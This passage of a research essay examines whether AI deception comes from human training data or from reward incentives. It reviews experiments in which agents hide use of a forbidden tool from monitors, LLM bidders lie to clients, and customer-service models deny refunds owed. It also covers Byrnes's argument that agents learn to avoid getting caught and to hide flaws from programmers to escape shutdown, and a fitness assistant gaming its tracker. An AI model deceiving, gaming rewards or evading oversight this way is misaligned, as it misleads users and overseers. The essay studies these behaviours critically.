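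Li and colleagues had more success when they trained the monitor alongside the agent. For each accusation, the monitor had to quote the behavior and the evidence against it. A separate model, which stayed fixed, checked the accusation and set a penalty *v*, and the agent received

reward − λ · v,

where λ controls the size of the penalty. The use of Insider Lookup fell to 0.0% in all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. As with the hand, the solution was to give the evaluator a better view, although here the evaluator also had to keep learning.

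All three models had learned from human text before the experiment, which enabled them to understand the tool's instructions and write plausible statements about their sources. They deceived the customer in 69% to 88% of role-playing cases before the researchers trained them for task success. The study therefore shows how a reward changes models that can already deceive, but not where that ability came from.

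## Whether training without human data removes deception

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. In January 2026 he left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every important way. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, which was Europe's largest ever seed (early-stage) funding round according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In an interview relayed in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. If AI systems deceive only because they learned it from people, a company that gives up human data should get honest systems without working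 on honesty directly.

Silver made the case for this approach with Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue mainly from ability, not safety. A system that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but the record of human work doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also think developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They want agents to learn continuously, over months or years, from the results of their own actions.

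Silver and Sutton also prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world, because a person who scores an agent's plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea that they fail to appreciate. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants help with fitness, or be an exam result for a user who wants to learn Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction would be used to adjust the network.

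They concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They don't list deception as a risk. They also see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behavior. People could correct a bad reward function step by step, before it did serious damage. Experiments in the physical world take time, which would slow an AI's attempts to improve itself.

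Their plan would remove less human influence than the talk of fossil fuel suggests. It would shrink one of the four channels through which people shape a system, recorded behavior. Even AlphaProof, their example from mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people before generating 100 million of its own. People would still choose the goals, and users would still judge the results. Human opponents, the channel that mattered least for the poker programs, would matter much more. An agent that kept learning from its users could learn what fools people, which Pluribus couldn't learn from the professionals it played.

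### Human text as the source of deception

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) defends the view that models learn deception from people. According to the paper, language models learn from the whole record of human dealings, including contracts, negotiations, conflicts and coercion. It treats blackmail by a model as part of the same pattern as market pricing and take-it-or-leave-it offers, extended to a situation where one side has far more power or information than the other. The paper argues that people find this surprising because they expect an intelligent system to reproduce only the acceptable part of the record.

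Human training data explains the form of a model's deception quite well. To blackmail someone, a system has to know that people fear exposure and will pay to avoid it, and human writing is full of examples. But a system without those examples wouldn't necessarily be honest. The regret-based learner in Kuhn's poker game began bluffing with a Jack after one update, and Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating during his test, although neither had any human behavior to imitate.

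The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some kinds of deception depend on human data. The Facebook bargaining programs' misuse of "I agree" seems to have worked because their partner took the words at face value. By contrast, DeepMind's selfish negotiators, which had no shared language, never learned to lie.

But an agent can find such a partner without training on recorded text. An assistant that learned to talk by dealing with people, as Silver and Sutton's might, would also have listeners who expect words to mean what they usually mean. The silence of DeepMind's selfish agents is therefore little reassurance that a self-taught assistant wouldn't deceive the users it talks to every day.

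### Human text as the source of honesty

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control reinforcement learning agents, thinks training without human data would make deception worse. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. He expects such systems to cooperate with people only while it benefits them (*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025).

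Byrnes's argument starts from a difference in how the two kinds of system learn from people. A language model that learns people tend to write a certain word in a certain context also acquires the habit of writing it there. It picks up human habits directly, including kindness, without being rewarded for them. A reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns only facts. In Byrnes's example, the agent sees a man join a queue and come away with ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it wants ice cream, but it doesn't learn that it ought to wait its turn.

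Most people care about norms for their own sake, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function. Without them, an agent that finds cooperation profitable in 95% of situations will cooperate only in those.

When an agent misbehaves today, its programmers switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well for now. But an agent good enough at planning would see being switched off as another obstacle, which it could avoid by keeping the programmers from noticing anything wrong.

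In a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he applies this to honesty. Optimization turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a lie gains an agent 1 point, and that the agent loses 10 points whenever someone catches it. If people catch a fraction *p* of lies of a certain kind, such a lie is worth on average

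1 − 10p,

which is positive when *p* is below 10%. Training with this penalty removes the lies that people catch more than one time in ten and rewards the rest. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it, unless people catch at least some lies of every kind.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a milder case for human data in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, including one that it would only pretend to share its designers' goals, and argue that all six are flawed. Even if they are right about extinction, a faithful imitator of people would still tell the lies that people tell.

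Some of the evidence supports Byrnes. Solly, the self-taught Liar's Poker program, bluffed, and the language models it played mostly didn't, but those models may have been cautious rather than honest. Li and colleagues' question-answering models are a better example, because training that rewarded only correct answers removed whatever restraint had kept them from using the forbidden tool.

But the same models deceived the customer in most of the role-playing cases even before that training, which is evidence against the idea that human text makes models honest.

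Byrnes's 95% argument assumes an agent that can tell when cooperation no longer benefits it. The Lausanne robots lacked this ability, so a robot bred to signal honestly among clones would keep doing so among rivals. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy could tell, and it waited to break a contract until retaliation was weak. This closely matches the pattern Byrnes predicts, but the researchers had built the option of betrayal into the program.

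His prediction about hiding from programmers goes well beyond any of these cases. None of the game programs or robots had any representation of the people who could switch them off. Ofria's organisms come closest, because they escaped a procedure that existed to eliminate them, but the trick evolved by natural selection without any organism planning it.

One reader of the essay on superintelligence suggested that, as developers give language models more and more reinforcement learning, a system built on human imitation might become a better planner while keeping human-like goals. This seems to be the central disagreement. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new science. He claims that the process choosing which new ideas to keep must choose by results if the models are to make progress,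 and that human text would matter less with each century. But the influence of human text could weaken without reversing, and the thought experiment doesn't show how fast honesty would fade compared with other habits. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this can differ between models and between kinds of misconduct.

### Rewards as the source of both

The remaining view is that an optimizer deceives when deception raises its score and is honest when honesty does, whatever data it learned from. Some version of this view appears in several works mentioned earlier, including the 2024 catalogue of AI risks. The Lausanne experiments are its best support, because the robots had no human data in any treatment, and the breeding scheme alone determined whether they signaled food or hid it. Kuhn's poker game also supports it, because doubling the bet is enough to produce an equilibrium in which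 nobody bluffs.

However, the same reward doesn't always produce the same behavior, and agents may not learn to deceive even when deception would score better. Ten training runs of *Hidden Agenda*, the game with an Impostor among the crew, had identical rules and rewards but settled into three different patterns of play. The red soldiers in *Rescue the General* would have scored somewhat better in disguise but didn't learn to disguise themselves without a bonus for it.

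Human data probably makes the most difference to how easily a system discovers deception. An agent that starts from random behavior has to stumble on a deceptive move when others happen to respond in a way that makes it succeed. A language model doesn't have to find deception by chance, because its training text describes thousands of excuses, scams and false promises. That text also describes honest dealing, so a reward for honesty should be easier to learn from as well. On this view, the data affects how quickly a system finds a strategy and which one it finds first, while the reward affects which strategy lasts.

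### Conditions for deception and for honesty

Four conditions recur in the cases where deception or concealment appeared. The table gives an example of each condition and the outcome in a similar setting without that condition.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' interests conflict | Unrelated robots stopped lighting up at the food | Robots in clone colonies gave honest signals, and Hanabi programs gave useful hints |
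| One party knows something that the other doesn't | Kuhn's second player bluffs with a Jack | A bluff gains nothing in chess against perfect play |
| The other party acts on the signal | "I agree" seems to have worked on a bargaining partner that never changed | Selfish negotiators had no reason to act on each other's symbols |
| Deceiving costs little | Diplomacy agents that broke contracts won two to three times as often as honest ones | An agent facing punishment kept almost all its contracts |

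Cases of misled evaluators fit the same pattern if the evaluator counts as the other party. The designers wanted the robot hand to grasp the ball, but training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp. The raters could not see the gap between hand and ball on camera, their choices determined the reward, and nobody penalized the trick because nobody had noticed it.

These conditions make deception advantageous but don't guarantee it, as the red soldiers show. A conflict of interest also doesn't have to end honesty at once. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, truthful messages first become vaguer.

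Honesty emerged among the robots that were clones or were bred as whole colonies, and among the DeepMind negotiators that shared a reward. Both experiments made the agents succeed or fail together, without rewarding honesty directly.

It is unclear whether Silver and Sutton's assistants would succeed or fail together with their users. Byrnes points out that a fitness assistant rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. The assistant wants high readings and the user wants to be fit, so their interests conflict wherever the readings can be wrong. The assistant would also act out of the user's sight much of the time. Because the user's satisfaction adjusts the reward, the assistant would benefit from keeping the user satisfied, with a misleading report if necessary.

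Grounded rewards would prevent some of the deception in the earlier cases. A sensor that weighed the ball would have given the hovering hand no reward, however convincing it looked. But the designers also need the user's feedback to correct the measurements, and that feedback depends on what the user knows. Silver and Sutton suggest changing the reward at the first signs of human concern, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good behavior. It should work much better for their example of an AI that fills the world with paperclips than for one whose users never find out about its mistakes.

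### Objections to generalizing from games and robots

Even if all of these results are correct, they may be weak evidence about AI systems in general. One reason is that the rules of poker permit bluffing and players accept it, so a program that bluffs has done nothing like lying to a customer.

This is correct as a moral judgment, but permission affects the learning algorithm only through the payoffs. Counterfactual regret minimization starts to bluff because the opponent sometimes folds, and it would do the same if the rules of poker condemned bluffing without penalizing it. The organisms and the hand also show that a system can learn to mislead without anyone's permission. Part of the objection still stands, though. The poker programs never faced a penalty for deceiving, so their behavior is weak evidence about systems that do.

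The agents are also narrow. A robot with 30 connection weights or a program that only plays Stratego is very different from an assistant that handles someone's finances. Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier self-taught systems never moved from closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, to the open-ended real world.

The narrowness of these agents makes them stronger evidence about how deception arises. If 30 weights are enough to learn to hide food, deception doesn't require general intelligence or an understanding of other minds. But it also makes them weaker evidence about broader systems, which could be more or less deceptive. A system that understands people better can find more ways to fool them, but it can also understand what they want and recognize that a user would object to something even when the reward doesn't account for it. Experiments with narrow agents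 can't show which effect would be larger.

Many of these systems have no language, so they can't lie in the ordinary sense of asserting something false. Functional deception doesn't need words, but bluffing and turning off a light are poor models of false statements, which depend on the listener's trust in a way that a costly bet doesn't.

The most serious objection is that designers rewarded these agents for success but not for honesty. Poker programs bluff because they learned to win chips, which doesn't show that a program also trained to tell the truth would bluff. Many developers of language models do train for honesty, so these cases are a poor guide to how their models will behave.

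Byrnes replies that honesty training rewards whatever appears honest. Li and colleagues' results were mixed. Penalties from a fixed monitor usually increased concealment, while a monitor that learned alongside the agent eliminated the misconduct. How well honesty training works depends on its quality, and the game programs provide no evidence about that. Language models do provide evidence, which is one reason to look at how they behave when honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

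### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had language models compete for business. Each of its 50 scenarios described a client's needs and gave two bidders private profiles of their real abilities, costs and timelines. The bidders tried to be chosen by the client, who saw only what they said about themselves. An auditor with access to the profiles then counted the false claims but didn't affect the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both client and auditor.

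After a session, each bidding model reviewed the transcript and result, drew a lesson about strategy, and rewrote its instructions. The researchers call this self-evolution, but it is much simpler than the artificial evolution of the Lausanne robots. The network's weights stayed fixed, there was no population, and each model revised its instructions once. The table gives the results when the instructions neither permitted nor prohibited deception.

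| Model | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns containing deception | Bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 4% → 36% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 40% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |

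Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously and is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy could displace it. Their data don't support either claim very well. The models told falsehoods in at least 84% of sessions before they had revised anything, so the revision increased an existing behavior. The share of sessions with a falsehood rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, which could be chance for any one model, though it rose in all six. The share of deceptive turns rose more, by 12 to 20 points. Testing for evolutionary stability would take many rounds, with honest bidders entering a population of deceptive ones.

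The increase in bids won is large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from lying. A model that has just read its rival's winning pitch can improve its own in many ways besides lying. When the researchers told the models to develop honest strategies instead, Gemini won every bid.

Even that result is hard to see as a success for honesty. In the honesty-guided runs, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral runs, although deception appeared in a smaller share of their turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort that honest bidders need to compete. But they define the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims, so either the auditor counted something other than lies or the instruction to be honest failed.

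The scenarios may also leave honest bidders little chance. The models won 2% to 10% of bids at first, and in the researchers' illustration, the agent loses because of its limited abilities and later wins with the same abilities. A weak bidder that describes itself accurately will usually lose, as it should. It is like a player holding a Jack in Kuhn's game, who can win the pot only by bluffing.

The researchers also tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario carried over to nine new ones. Without any revision, the models won 11% to 22% of the new bids. With strategies the researchers had steered toward deception, Gemini and Qwen won all of them. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%, or about six of the nine. Ying and colleagues think that deception generalizes because it doesn't depend on the details of the job. This is plausible, since a bidder can claim ten years of experience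 in any field, but nine scenarios are limited evidence that deception generalizes.

The most interesting evidence is about intention. After neutral revision, the models' written reflections contained explicit decisions to deceive in 80% of turns for Gemini and 60% for Qwen. When asked afterward, the models also identified every deceptive claim that the auditor had found. After revision steered toward deception, Gemini identified only 67% and Qwen 70%. A model that writes down a plan to mislead the client and then does so is a much better candidate for intentional deception than a poker network, although its stated reasons may not be what produced its behavior.

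### Customers who are owed a refund

Some of a language model's falsehoods are mistakes, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks what the model knows. Its test, KnownLieBench, puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits and health-insurance claims. Each of the 112 cases is based on a real law or company policy. The customer is entitled to what they ask for in 64 cases, and the company is right to refuse in the other 48.

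The researchers first ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment card, and score it for deception only if it answers correctly. The model then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns under one of three conditions. In the first, its instructions give it a private business reason to avoid paying but never mention lying. In the second, they tell it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The third is a control with no conflict of interest. The judge, GPT-5.1, must quote the exact words of any lie.

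The customer starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent, which determines how often they check its claims against the policy. Detected lies reduce trust in later conversations, and honest conversations gradually restore it. Unlike the bidding study, this test includes a listener who responds and a form of punishment.

Eighteen models took part, each in 1,008 conversations. Some rarely lied when they had only the business reason to, while others lied in several of the eight areas. Explicit instructions to lie increased lying substantially in most of them. In five of the areas, the most common method was to invent a company policy.

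All 18 models faced the same incentive, customers and rules but behaved very differently, so much of the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. This is evidence against the view that the reward alone determines whether a model deceives. It is also evidence against the view that human text makes models deceptive or honest, since all of them learned from enormous amounts of it. Developers differ in what they do after this initial training on human text, which seems a likely source of the variation, though the comparison can't establish it.

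The researchers also trained the models further. Training for honesty significantly reduced lying under the business incentive, while rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase it. Training that graded models on deception left the frequency of lies under the incentive about the same, but made lies more successful in the control conversations. Honesty was therefore easier to teach than dishonesty, at least with these methods. This may be because models trained on human text start with some resistance to lying, as Byrnes would expect, or because the rewards were too weak or the training too short to overcome habits the developers had already instilled.

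### Separating human text from incentives

Neither study can show whether language models would lie to clients and customers without having learned from people, because all the models had been trained on human sales pitches, complaints and excuses before the first session. Most had also been trained further, with people or other models rewarding some answers over others. When a model claims experience it doesn't have, it may be imitating a salesman, trying to win the contract, or imitating a salesman in order to win the contract.

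To separate the effects of human data and incentives, researchers would have to vary each independently on the same task. KnownLieBench varies the incentive for models that have read human text, and the Lausanne experiments did so for robots that hadn't, but a refund dispute and a foraging arena are too different to compare. Liar's Poker comes closer, because Solly and the language models played the same game for the same stakes. But Solly had played billions of hands for reward and the language models had no comparable practice, so they differed in practice as well as in exposure to human data.

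A feasible experiment would start with agents trained without human data on a shared reward, such as DeepMind's cooperative negotiators, and let them develop a code they both rely on. The researchers would then split the reward so that each agent gained at the other's expense, and keep measuring what the messages revealed. This would repeat with symbols what happened with the robots' lights. If agents began to send false messages before their partners stopped listening, it would show that a system can learn to lie in a language without human examples. If the code decayed into noise, it would suggest that lying requires listeners who are slow to lose trust, as people often are.

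The opposite experiment, removing deception from a language model's training text, is harder to design. Lies appear in novels, history, court reports and ordinary conversation, and much of this text also condemns them. A filter that removed the condemnation along with the lies might produce a model that deceives less because it has learned fewer ways to deceive, or more because it has never read that lying is wrong.

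Researchers could more cheaply run a test such as KnownLieBench on the same model at each stage of its development, starting with the version that has only learned to predict text. That version follows instructions badly, so they would have to present the customer's case as a transcript for it to continue. Its continuations would show how often the agents in human writing lie about a refund, and testing later versions would show how further training changed that rate.
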